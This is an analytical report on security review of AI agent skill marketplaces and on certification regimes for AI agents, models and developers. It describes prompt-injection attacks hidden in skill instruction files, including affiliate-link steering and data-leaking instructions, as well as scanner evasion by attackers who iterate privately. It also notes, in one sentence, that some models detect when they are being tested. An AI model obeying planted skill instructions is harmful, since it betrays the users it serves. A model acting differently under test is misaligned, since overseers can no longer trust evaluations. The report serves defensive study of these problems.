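The best evidence for review would compare infection rates between people who install only reviewed software and people who don't. Google could make this comparison because its Play Protect scanner checks apps from Google Play and from elsewhere on the same phones. In its report for 2025, Google says Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, but the report gives no matching figure for apps inside it and no count of phones that had either kind. Even a comparison of rates could mislead, since people who install apps from random websites may take more risks in other ways.

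Some indirect evidence suggests that review makes attacks harder. Objective-See tested a similar fake Flash campaign whose malware lacked Apple's approval, and macOS blocked it with no option to continue. So notarisation did stop attackers who hadn't tried to evade it. XcodeGhost may have passed review only because it was so mild. If so, Apple's reviewers limited what malware could do in the store, even though they failed to keep it out.

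Attackers who submit malware for approval also give the reviewer a sample of it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) calls this a big gamble, because Apple can use the sample to improve its detection even if the malware gets through. It also says Apple may have caught notarised malware before Shlayer and quietly revoked it. Outsiders found the harm in all the cases above, but this is partly because stores have little reason to publicise the cases they find themselves.

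A scan's usefulness also depends on who submits the software. In *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware*, a developer argues that notarisation does little against a determined attacker, who controls the app and can keep changing it. But it can stop honest developers from accidentally distributing malware, as some did with XcodeGhost. They aren't trying to evade the scan, so even a simple one has a good chance of catching the malware once somebody has identified it.

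### Which lessons apply to agent tools

The attack on Ledger Tidy, the invoice skill that began following altered instructions from a web page, works much like the fake messaging app. In both, the reviewer examines a harmless file that later fetches something harmful. This kind of attack is harder to screen for in a skill. A calculator app that downloads and runs a script is suspicious whatever the script contains, but many useful skills have to read web pages, and an agent may treat any text it reads as an instruction.

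Something like XcodeGhost could happen to skills too. Many authors now write skills with an AI model or start from a shared template. If an attacker altered a popular template, the same hidden instruction could appear in hundreds of skills from honest publishers, each with an accurate "verified publisher" mark. A scanner that compared new skills with one another might detect the repeated text, much as Apple's software already checks for similarities between apps.

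Code editor extensions are an intermediate case because they are conventional programs that often run alongside the same source code and passwords as a coding agent. Koi Security notes that MITRE gave these extensions their own category in its widely used catalogue of attack techniques shortly before RedDirection was discovered.

A good record is weaker evidence for a skill than for an extension. ShadyPanda's publisher waited years before attacking its users, and most skills are too new to have a record that long. The stores' experience with volume applies more directly to skills. Apple attributes a surge in submissions to AI programming tools, and the Chrome Web Store's reviews slowed as submissions rose. Google responded in part by limiting each publisher to two extensions by default, which also makes it harder to flood the store from one account. A similar limit would not affect the typical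 skill publisher, who has only one skill.

Other parts of store review depend on technical controls that skills lack. A Chrome reviewer can start from the list of permissions an extension requests, which the browser enforces, whereas a skill's reviewer has to work out from the text what an agent might do. Google's ban on disguised code would also be less useful for skills, because a harmful instruction can be written in clear English. Google can disable a malicious extension in every copy of Chrome, which is much harder to do with a skill that users have copied into their own folders.

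An extension's code runs the same way until someone changes the code or the browser, but a skill's effect also depends on the model using it. One model may ignore a planted instruction that another follows. If a reviewer tests a skill by running it with one model, the result may no longer hold when the provider replaces that model, even if the skill's hash hasn't changed.

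## Reviewing agent skills and plugins before they are listed

A reviewer of agent skills has to work out what the code does, as with an ordinary app, but also has to predict what an agent will do after reading the skill's written instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found 632 instances of attack techniques in 157 malicious skills. Of these instances, 84.2% were in the instruction file, SKILL.md, and only 8.5% were in code.

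### Why a skill is harder to review than an app

A skill's instructions can do harm even if it contains no malware. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill that claimed to compare foreign banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled. The agent then always recommended those products through links that earned the publisher money, and the recommendations looked to the user like expert advice.

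Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on who follows it. "Send the error logs to Marlow's support desk" is routine inside Marlow, the fictional publisher of Ledger Tidy, but could leak another company's data. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MalSkillBench* that malice usually lies in the relationship between what a skill does and its stated purpose. Reading a password, for example, is necessary for a skill that logs in to a service but not for a calculator.

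Malicious skills tend to look ordinary. Liu, Chen and colleagues found one called math-calculator that gave the attacker full control of the user's machine. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills hid their attack behind a harmless cover story.

Legitimate skills sometimes look like attacks. The security company Trail of Bits points out in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that Anthropic's own skills for Office documents contain a script that loads extra compiled code into another program. The script probably does this to get around a restriction in the environment where Claude runs, but Trail of Bits could hardly imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *nvidia-nemoclaw* (2026), an automated audit, rates as "SAFE" a skill whose instructions download a script from NVIDIA's official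 website and run it immediately. If the script came from a stranger's address instead, the same command would be the technique that Liu, Chen and colleagues found most often in malicious skills.

Skills that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how misleading output from one skill can trigger a risky action by another. No reviewer can test every combination, because a marketplace with 67,000 skills has more than two billion possible pairs.

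### What each method sees, misses and costs

*Pattern matching* is the cheapest method. Software compares a skill's files with known malware and searches them for suspicious code or phrases. It misses attacks that use new wording, and it can't tell an attack from a discussion of one. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *nemoclaw-user* (2026) overruled one such alarm because the flagged text was security documentation explaining how to detect an attack. Most alarms turn out to be false. Pattern rules, with some help from a language model, flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues collected. The researchers confirmed 157 of those as malicious, or about 1 in 27.

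A *language model as reviewer* can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and compare them with its stated purpose. In Guo, Jia and colleagues' tests, software company Sentry's scanner caught 28.7% of malicious skills with fixed rules alone. Adding a language model raised that to 98.4%, but also raised the share of benign skills flagged from 13.7% to 23.4%. The model also has to assess whether the author's explanation for a suspicious step is credible, as with Anthropic's Office skills. Each review costs money, and Trail of Bits thinks this pushes scanners towards cheaper, weaker models.

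*Running the skill in isolation* shows what its code does. Liu, Chen and colleagues put each of their 4,287 candidate skills in a container with fake passwords and keys, ran it several times with different inputs, and recorded its network connections and file access. This narrowed the list to 762, which two researchers then read.

The test stopped after 60 seconds. The researchers later examined a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 93.2% contained code waiting for a condition the test never met. Such code isn't necessarily malicious, so it is unclear how many attacks the test missed this way. But another 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the test missed about 80 malicious skills of this kind.

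Isolation also reveals little about attacks that only change what the agent says. Guo, Jia and colleagues found a median of seven traces, such as opened files or network connections, for each attack that used code alone. Attacks made of instructions left no such traces, so they had to use a second language model to judge the agent's replies. Running 98,380 skills one at a time, for a minute each, would take 68 days, but a marketplace can run many containers at once.

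*Human review* takes the most labour. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent two person-months labelling 500 skills by hand. At 160 working hours a month, that is about 38 minutes per skill, so a marketplace that receives 500 new skills a day would need 40 full-time reviewers. People are better at recognising a legitimate security tool or asking a publisher what a strange line is for, but they often need evidence from the other methods. The two researchers who read the 762 skills disagreed about nine until they looked at further material, such as recordings of network traffic.

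### What happened at ClawHub

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security reported that it had reviewed all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Koi linked 335 of them to a single campaign it called ClawHavoc. Typically, a skill in this campaign listed another program as a requirement and directed the agent or its user to instructions that installed malware. The antivirus company Bitdefender put the malicious share higher, at about 17% of the skills it analysed.

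OpenClaw responded within days by sending every skill to VirusTotal, which The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) also reported. OpenClaw describes the process as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into one file, computes its SHA-256 hash and looks for that hash in VirusTotal's records.
2. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the file by a language model, ClawHub uploads the skill. Code Insight, a reviewer built on Google's Gemini model, then reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to.
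3. ClawHub approves the skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
4. VirusTotal scans every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". It also added ClawScan, its own reviewer, which uses an OpenAI agent to look for risks that virus scanners aren't designed to find.

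Unit 42 watched the marketplace from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for stock traders and used the same template as the more than 300 skills in ClawHavoc. A third was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly described it in March. ClawHub could have removed it without a scanner by following published research. The other two were the skill with paid links and one that made agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme to inflate the price of a token. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

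In June, ClawHub added a third scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector. ClawScan now uses the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own pattern matching, along with the publisher's history, to label each new version Clean, Suspicious or Malicious before publication. OpenClaw released the results for 67,453 skills, of which ClawScan labeled 206 malicious and 25,504, or 38%, suspicious.

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the skills flagged at all, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 judged malicious, so the skills it flagged were less likely than average to be judged malicious. This makes sense if SkillSpector mostly measures how much damage a skill could do, not whether its author means harm. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206, but ClawScan receives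 VirusTotal's result as an input to its verdict, so some agreement between them was inevitable.

### Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than 25%.

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) describes a study of 3,984 skills, most of them from ClawHub, by the security company Snyk. The researchers' scanner, which combines fixed rules with language models, found at least one critical problem in 534 skills. They then confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious. This is a minimum because they did not have time to check every flagged skill, according to the technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

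*MalSkills* (2026) describes a larger scan, of 150,000 skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already had some form of security screening.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two directories, December 2025 | Any security weakness | 26.1% |
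| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub, February 2026 | A critical finding by the scanner | 13.4% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 from ClawHub, February 2026 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| OpenClaw | 67,453 from ClawHub | Malicious, according to ClawScan | 0.31% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,000 from seven registries | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
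| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two directories, January 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by running and reading | 0.16% |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The highest and lowest figures in the table come from the same two directories, a month apart, and Yi Liu was the first author of both studies. The 26.1% includes deliberate malice, careless code and risky habits, such as not fixing the version of an outside library. It also comes from an automated detector, and 13.3% of its alarms were wrong when checked against skills the researchers had labelled by hand. The 0.16% covers only skills that the researchers saw misbehave and judged to be deliberately harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues applied a strict standard to popular ClawHub skills, and more than 90% of those they audited failed.

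Timing and source also matter. Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub while attackers were flooding it, whereas the two directories mostly indexed code already on GitHub.

A few attackers also have a large effect on the totals. One was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and without that attacker the rate would have been 0.07%. Marketplaces delete malicious skills when somebody reports them, so any snapshot leaves some out. Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills because their code was no longer online.

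The lower figures give someone deciding whether to install a skill a better idea of the chance of a deliberate attack, although each is probably too low. The 26.1% figure is more useful to a marketplace that wants to know how many publishers need advice on writing safer skills.

### How many malicious skills the scanners catch

Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones to test scanners. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks, 27 came from the scanners' own test files, and a language model wrote the other 3,214. The researchers kept a generated skill only if its attack worked in a test run or the agent recognised and refused it.

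| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

By the formula given earlier, a skill would be about 47 times less likely to be malicious after approval by the best Sentry scanner, but only 1.3 times less likely after approval by VirusTotal. However, the Sentry scanner would also reject almost a quarter of benign skills.

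According to the paper's summary, the strongest detector "collapses" on attacks made of instructions. The detailed results contradict this, since Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of them. The description better fits scanners such as AI-Infra-Guard, which caught 99.2% of attacks made of code but 74.8% of those made of instructions.

VirusTotal did far better on the 703 real skills, catching 87.9% of them. Most of these tried to install malware, which it detected 99.3% of the time, but it caught only 3 of the 33 skills that stole passwords or keys. Some of its success may be hindsight, because the researchers found the real skills by starting from public reports, which antivirus companies can also read. VirusTotal's low rate of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because the benign skills came from ClawHub and had already passed its screening.

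None of these numbers measures how well a scanner performs against someone trying to evade it. The researchers' system checked that its attacks worked but didn't revise them to get past any particular scanner.

### Attackers who can practise

In June 2026, Trail of Bits tested the scanners used by ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, a marketplace run by the software company Vercel, and got a malicious skill past each of them.

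The company argues that this weakness is built into public scanners. An attacker can scan a skill privately, change it and scan it again until it passes, then submit only that version to the marketplace. A limit on repeated submissions, like the one Chettupalli and Dingari simulated, doesn't help because the failed attempts never reach the marketplace.

Keeping the scanner secret would force attackers to test their attacks on the marketplace itself, where each attempt gives the marketplace a sample and may lead to the attacker losing an account. But secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find and fix weaknesses. Cisco's scanner, for example, is open to inspection, and Trail of Bits sent improvements after testing it. Secrecy also isn't enough on its own, as shown by the malware that Apple notarised.

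Scanning is useful because many attackers don't test their skills against a scanner before publishing them. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real skills in Guo, Jia and colleagues' collection, and 86.3% of the 703 used the same trick of a fake required program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one group that had generated more than 40 skills from a single pattern. A scanner that recognises a pattern can block all the copies with almost no extra work. That would have been worth doing in February 2026, even if a skilled attacker could have got around it in an afternoon. It is less certain how long the benefit lasts, since attackers whose skills are blocked have a reason to start testing them against scanners.

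Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces scan every submission and hold any skill with a critical finding until a person has read it. If 13.4% of submissions had critical findings, the rate Snyk reported, a marketplace with 500 submissions a day would need five or six human reviewers instead of 40. An attacker who had practised against the scanner would still get through, because no person reads a skill that passes the scan. The marketplace could reduce this problem by also sending reviewers a random sample of the skills that pass, since attackers can't practise against human reviewers in private.

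Trail of Bits advises organisations to avoid public marketplaces for sensitive work and use small collections chosen by people they trust. It publishes one such collection. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, which gives this advice some support. But those skills were popular rather than vetted, and Snyk warns that attackers can inflate download counts.

The evidence supports scanning everything, but not putting a green tick beside whatever passes.

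### What "verified" means in each marketplace

Anthropic has the clearest labels. Its *Connector verification* describes two levels in the company's directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services through MCP servers. Anthropic has reviewed "Verified" connectors for quality and security. "Community" connectors have passed automated checks, but Anthropic has not reviewed them in depth, and Claude reminds the user of this before connecting. A third label, "Custom", marks connectors that users add themselves and Anthropic has not reviewed at all.

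The definition of "Verified" doesn't mention a version or a date, and developers can change a connector's tools at any time. Anthropic does promise in its directory policy to keep reviewing connectors after the initial review. It also publishes a checklist of what it examines, organised around the most common reasons for rejection. The checklist helps honest developers more than attackers, because many of the checks concern how well the tools work. Plugins have a similar arrangement, with the "Anthropic Verified" badge as the higher level. Developers must publish a plugin's source code before it is listed, so outsiders can check it too.

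NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" when it has catalogued, scanned and signed the skill and documented it with a *skill card*, a file that lists its owner, dependencies, limitations and known risks. NVIDIA applies the label to skills that its own product teams publish, so under the ISO definitions it is a first-party statement. It can show users that a skill comes from NVIDIA, but not that anyone independent has examined it. NVIDIA plans to add standard measurements of each skill's performance.

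ClawHub uses NVIDIA's skill card format for third-party skills. Each card lists who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw says it verifies this information itself instead of copying the publisher's description. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and don't block a skill on their own. ClawHub also accepts only certain file types, which Trail of Bits praises because it rules out many attacks without limiting what skills can usefully do.

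On skills.sh, three outside companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, provide the results. Gen's audits name the auditor and the date and list the risky behaviour they found. This is more informative than a badge, but the summary can undo the benefit. For the NVIDIA skill that downloads and runs a script, the summary shows "SAFE" next to the label "REMOTE_CODE_EXECUTION".

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans an official plugin marketplace for Harness, its agent platform, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Harness already has about 35,000 third-party plugins, and around 60% of its active users have made or installed at least one, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). DeepSeek has promised better plugin security but has not announced how it will review submissions.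 The review will matter more than in most marketplaces because Harness lets plugins replace its built-in functions. DeepSeek also intends to give plugin authors free use of its models and recommend their work. If it starts recommending plugins before it has a review process, users may take the recommendation as a sign of safety.

### What a listing could say after a clean scan

Suppose that Ledger Tidy 2.3 passes a scan by a fictional product called ExampleScan. A truthful listing might read:

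> On 4 November 2026, ExampleScan 5.1 read all six files in Ledger Tidy 2.3 and found no known malware and no instructions that conflict with the skill's stated purpose. Nobody ran the skill, and no person reviewed it. The skill can read your invoice folder. It also fetches tax rates from Marlow's website, which the scan did not cover. In its latest public test, ExampleScan missed 2% of malicious skills and flagged 23% of harmless ones. The test did not include attackers who had practised against the scanner.

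The listing should also give the package's hash. ClawHub's skill cards and Gen's audits already contain some of this information. Error rates would be harder to get, because an independent tester would have to repeat a test like the one by Guo, Jia and colleagues whenever the scanner or its language model changed. Until a marketplace has results from such a test, it can list the error rate as unknown.

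## Certifying models and the companies that run them

A skill scanner reads a fixed set of files. The agent that follows the skill also depends on a language model, the software around it and the company that runs both, and each must be examined differently.

Suppose Marlow, the publisher of Ledger Tidy, also sells an invoice agent built on another company's model. Tests of the model could show how often it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. Tests of the agent would also cover the email tool Marlow connected and any limits on whom the agent may email. An audit of Marlow would check who approves changes and what staff do after a leak. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Even if the model ignores 99% of hidden instructions, the agent may be allowed to email anyone, and Marlow's staff may never read the error logs.

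### The company: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines an organisation follows to manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. It works much like ISO 27001, which covers information security. An annex lists 38 controls, according to CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost*.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the system, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor does a shorter check of how the system is operating and of a sample of the annex's controls, according to the Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

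The standard sets no maximum rate at which an agent may leak data or make things up. An auditor can confirm that Marlow assessed the risk of its invoice agent sending files to strangers, chose a response and followed up on it. Marlow largely decides for itself whether the response works well enough.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for certifiers. One clause, reproduced in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. NABCB is an Indian accreditation body, an organization that checks certifiers. A company can also buy a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has checked, so its customers should ask who accredited the issuer.

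Most of the cost of certification comes before the audit. CertBetter, which writes for companies seeking certification, estimates that most organisations spend two to three times the audit fee on preparation. Its *ISO 42001 Cost Breakdown by Line Item* puts consultants' fees at $8,000 to $45,000, probably in Australian dollars, the currency CertBetter uses elsewhere. These are one vendor's figures, and the cost depends heavily on the organisation's size.

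### The product: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. The certification has 51 requirements on matters such as secret keys, isolated execution and human oversight, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written by the first firm that AIUC authorised to do the audits, describes the process:

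1. The company chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in its policies and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the company close those gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and obedience to planted instructions.
4. An auditor compares the evidence with the standard.

The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes new technical tests at least every three months. Fin, which sells a certified customer service agent, adds that certification doesn't guarantee an agent is safe. Schellman and Sensiba don't list a price for their audits.

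In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent it had developed. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, but the announcement gives no failure rate, so a reader can't tell whether it failed none or 50. A customer would need the full report, which should also identify the version of AIUC's standard, since AIUC revises it every quarter.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Zeltser recommends that customers check these against what they will use and ask for the latest quarterly results.

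Zeltser's main concern is how many roles AIUC has. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps applicants prepare, which the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers would forbid. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because failures by certified agents would cost their insurance business money. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, since the cover comes through the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

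It is also unclear who has this insurance. Stan reports that it protects customers who use a certified agent, while Zeltser describes insurance that can be bought once certification is in place. A customer relying on it should ask to see the policy, including its limits and exclusions.

When Zeltser assessed AIUC-1, its status as a "standard" was based only on AIUC's own claim, but it may now be gaining some outside authority. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, has partnered with AIUC on a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents.

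### The model and its developer: AVERI's assurance levels

Certification is less developed for models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Some developers give assessors more access, but usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

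Brundage leads the work at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for *frontier* developers, those whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. A higher level means that the auditor takes less on trust:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system.
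- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still fewer assumptions for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

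Auditors should examine the developer as well as the model, even when the question is whether the model is safe. A developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or thieves can steal a safe model and remove its safeguards. Tests of the released model would reveal neither risk, so an auditor would also need access to staff, governance records and details of training.

Under the proposal, each finding would state the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stopped being true, rather than on a fixed date. If a finding depended on a particular safety filter, for example, removing the filter would end the finding that day, even if the audit was only a week old. This suits AI better than an expiry date, but someone has to notice when an assumption no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitoring fast changes automatically and conducting new reviews after major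 releases or serious incidents.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for AIUC, so they may benefit if companies buy more audits. The levels would be useful even to someone who doubts that more audits are needed. A reader who saw "AAL-1" on a certificate would know that the auditor had largely relied on the company's information, which a plain "independently audited" badge doesn't show.

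| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AVERI's levels (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's AI management system | One agent | A frontier developer and its models |
| Examiner | A certification body | AIUC, plus an auditor it accredits | Independent auditors with confidential access |
| Validity | Three years, with yearly checks | 12 months, with tests every three months | Until a stated assumption fails |
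| Cost | Audit fee, plus two to three times as much for preparation (one vendor's estimate) | Four to ten weeks' work; auditors list no price | No established price |

### Why a model is harder to certify than a machine part

A steel hook that holds two tonnes in a test will almost certainly hold one, but tests of a language model have no such scale from easy to hard. A model may refuse a blunt request to send out a folder of invoices, then comply when somebody presents the same request as a bookkeeping rule.

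Testers can't try every wording either. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts just 20 tokens long. Most would be gibberish, but planted instructions can look like gibberish too.

A sample of tests can still put a limit on the failure rate, but not a very reassuring one. Suppose an agent passes 900 tests out of 900, about as many as KPMG's agent underwent, and that the tests are a random sample of its future work. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this perfect score is

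(1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰.

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.33%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 300, which is about 33 failures a day for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day. That rate may be acceptable if the agent's failures are clumsy sentences, but not if it sends money to thieves.

Testers choose difficult cases rather than sampling at random, so an agent may do better in ordinary use than in the tests. Attackers look for cases the testers missed, and they can keep trying, like publishers who resubmit a rejected skill.

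The consequences of a failure also depend on the tools attached to the model. A model that misreads an account number makes a typo if it can only draft text, but a wrong payment if it can use the company's bank account. Schellman notes that an agent's behaviour can change with the available tools and the replies it gets from other systems. A certifier who tests only the model can't know what customers will connect to it.

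Some models can also tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this has become more common.

Some claims about an agent don't depend on how its model behaves. If Marlow's agent runs in a container with no network connection, a certifier can inspect the container and confirm that the agent can't email anyone, whatever the model writes. This claim is much more like the hook's load rating. A certifier should rely on such limits where it can, and report the results of behavioural tests as the number of failures in a described set of attempts.

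Two hooks from the same factory can differ, but every exact copy of a model has identical weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This gives models an advantage over hooks only if the public gets the same model that the testers had.

### The Llama 4 ranking

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its high score on LMArena, where it ranked second. The website ranks models by votes from visitors, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one.

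The model in second place was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it had released. Meta mentioned this in a note to a chart in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site tightened its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

LMArena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe. The votes were genuine, and the ranking was correct for the model Meta supplied. A safety certificate could mislead people in the same way, even if nobody lied about a test result. A company might submit a version with a strict safety filter, then release one with a looser filter because early customers complained about refusals.

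For a downloadable model, the certifier can prevent this by publishing a hash of the weights it tested. For a hosted model, the certifier could open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and regularly repeat some of the tests on the public service.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must show that a *high-risk* AI system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The procedure for showing this is called a *conformity assessment*.

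For most uses on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, including screening job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan, the provider assesses its own system without a third party. According to the Act's preamble, the law limits the role of professional certifiers at first because they have mostly worked on product safety, where the risks are different.

Some systems do need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do assessments. If AI is part of a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs outside assessment under other EU laws, the notified body examines the AI too. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, also need one unless they have fully applied official EU standards or specifications. BSI, the British standards organisation, already sells assessments of biometric systems under the Act, as well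 as AIUC certification.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for systems on the high-risk list. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the relevant deadlines. According to European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide updated in October 2026, the dates are now as follows:

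| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The section on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems on the high-risk list |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of *harmonised standards*, which are EU-recognised technical standards. If a system follows them, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. If they aren't ready by December 2027, providers of hiring software will have to assess themselves without agreed standards, and providers of biometric systems may lose the option of assessing themselves.

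Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers more than an assessor's fee, so it isn't comparable with the price of an audit.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate obligations under the Act and don't need a conformity assessment. The Commission hasn't yet requested harmonised standards for them and points developers to a code of practice. Following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. An invoice agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so Marlow could sell one in the EU without a conformity assessment.

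### The US dispute over licensing evaluators

Two proposals for a US federal law would require outside evaluators to assess leading AI companies for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, includes standards and licences for evaluators, while a draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on 16 October, has neither. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two.

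Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the US Department of Commerce but could certify their own competence. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

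The main argument for licences is that companies have little reason to choose a strict evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Customers might prefer a company with a stricter evaluator, but the people harmed by a catastrophe may not be customers. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so fixing a problem would take another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI objects to combining such a rigid system with a ban on many state safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws, but it would regulate the evaluators.

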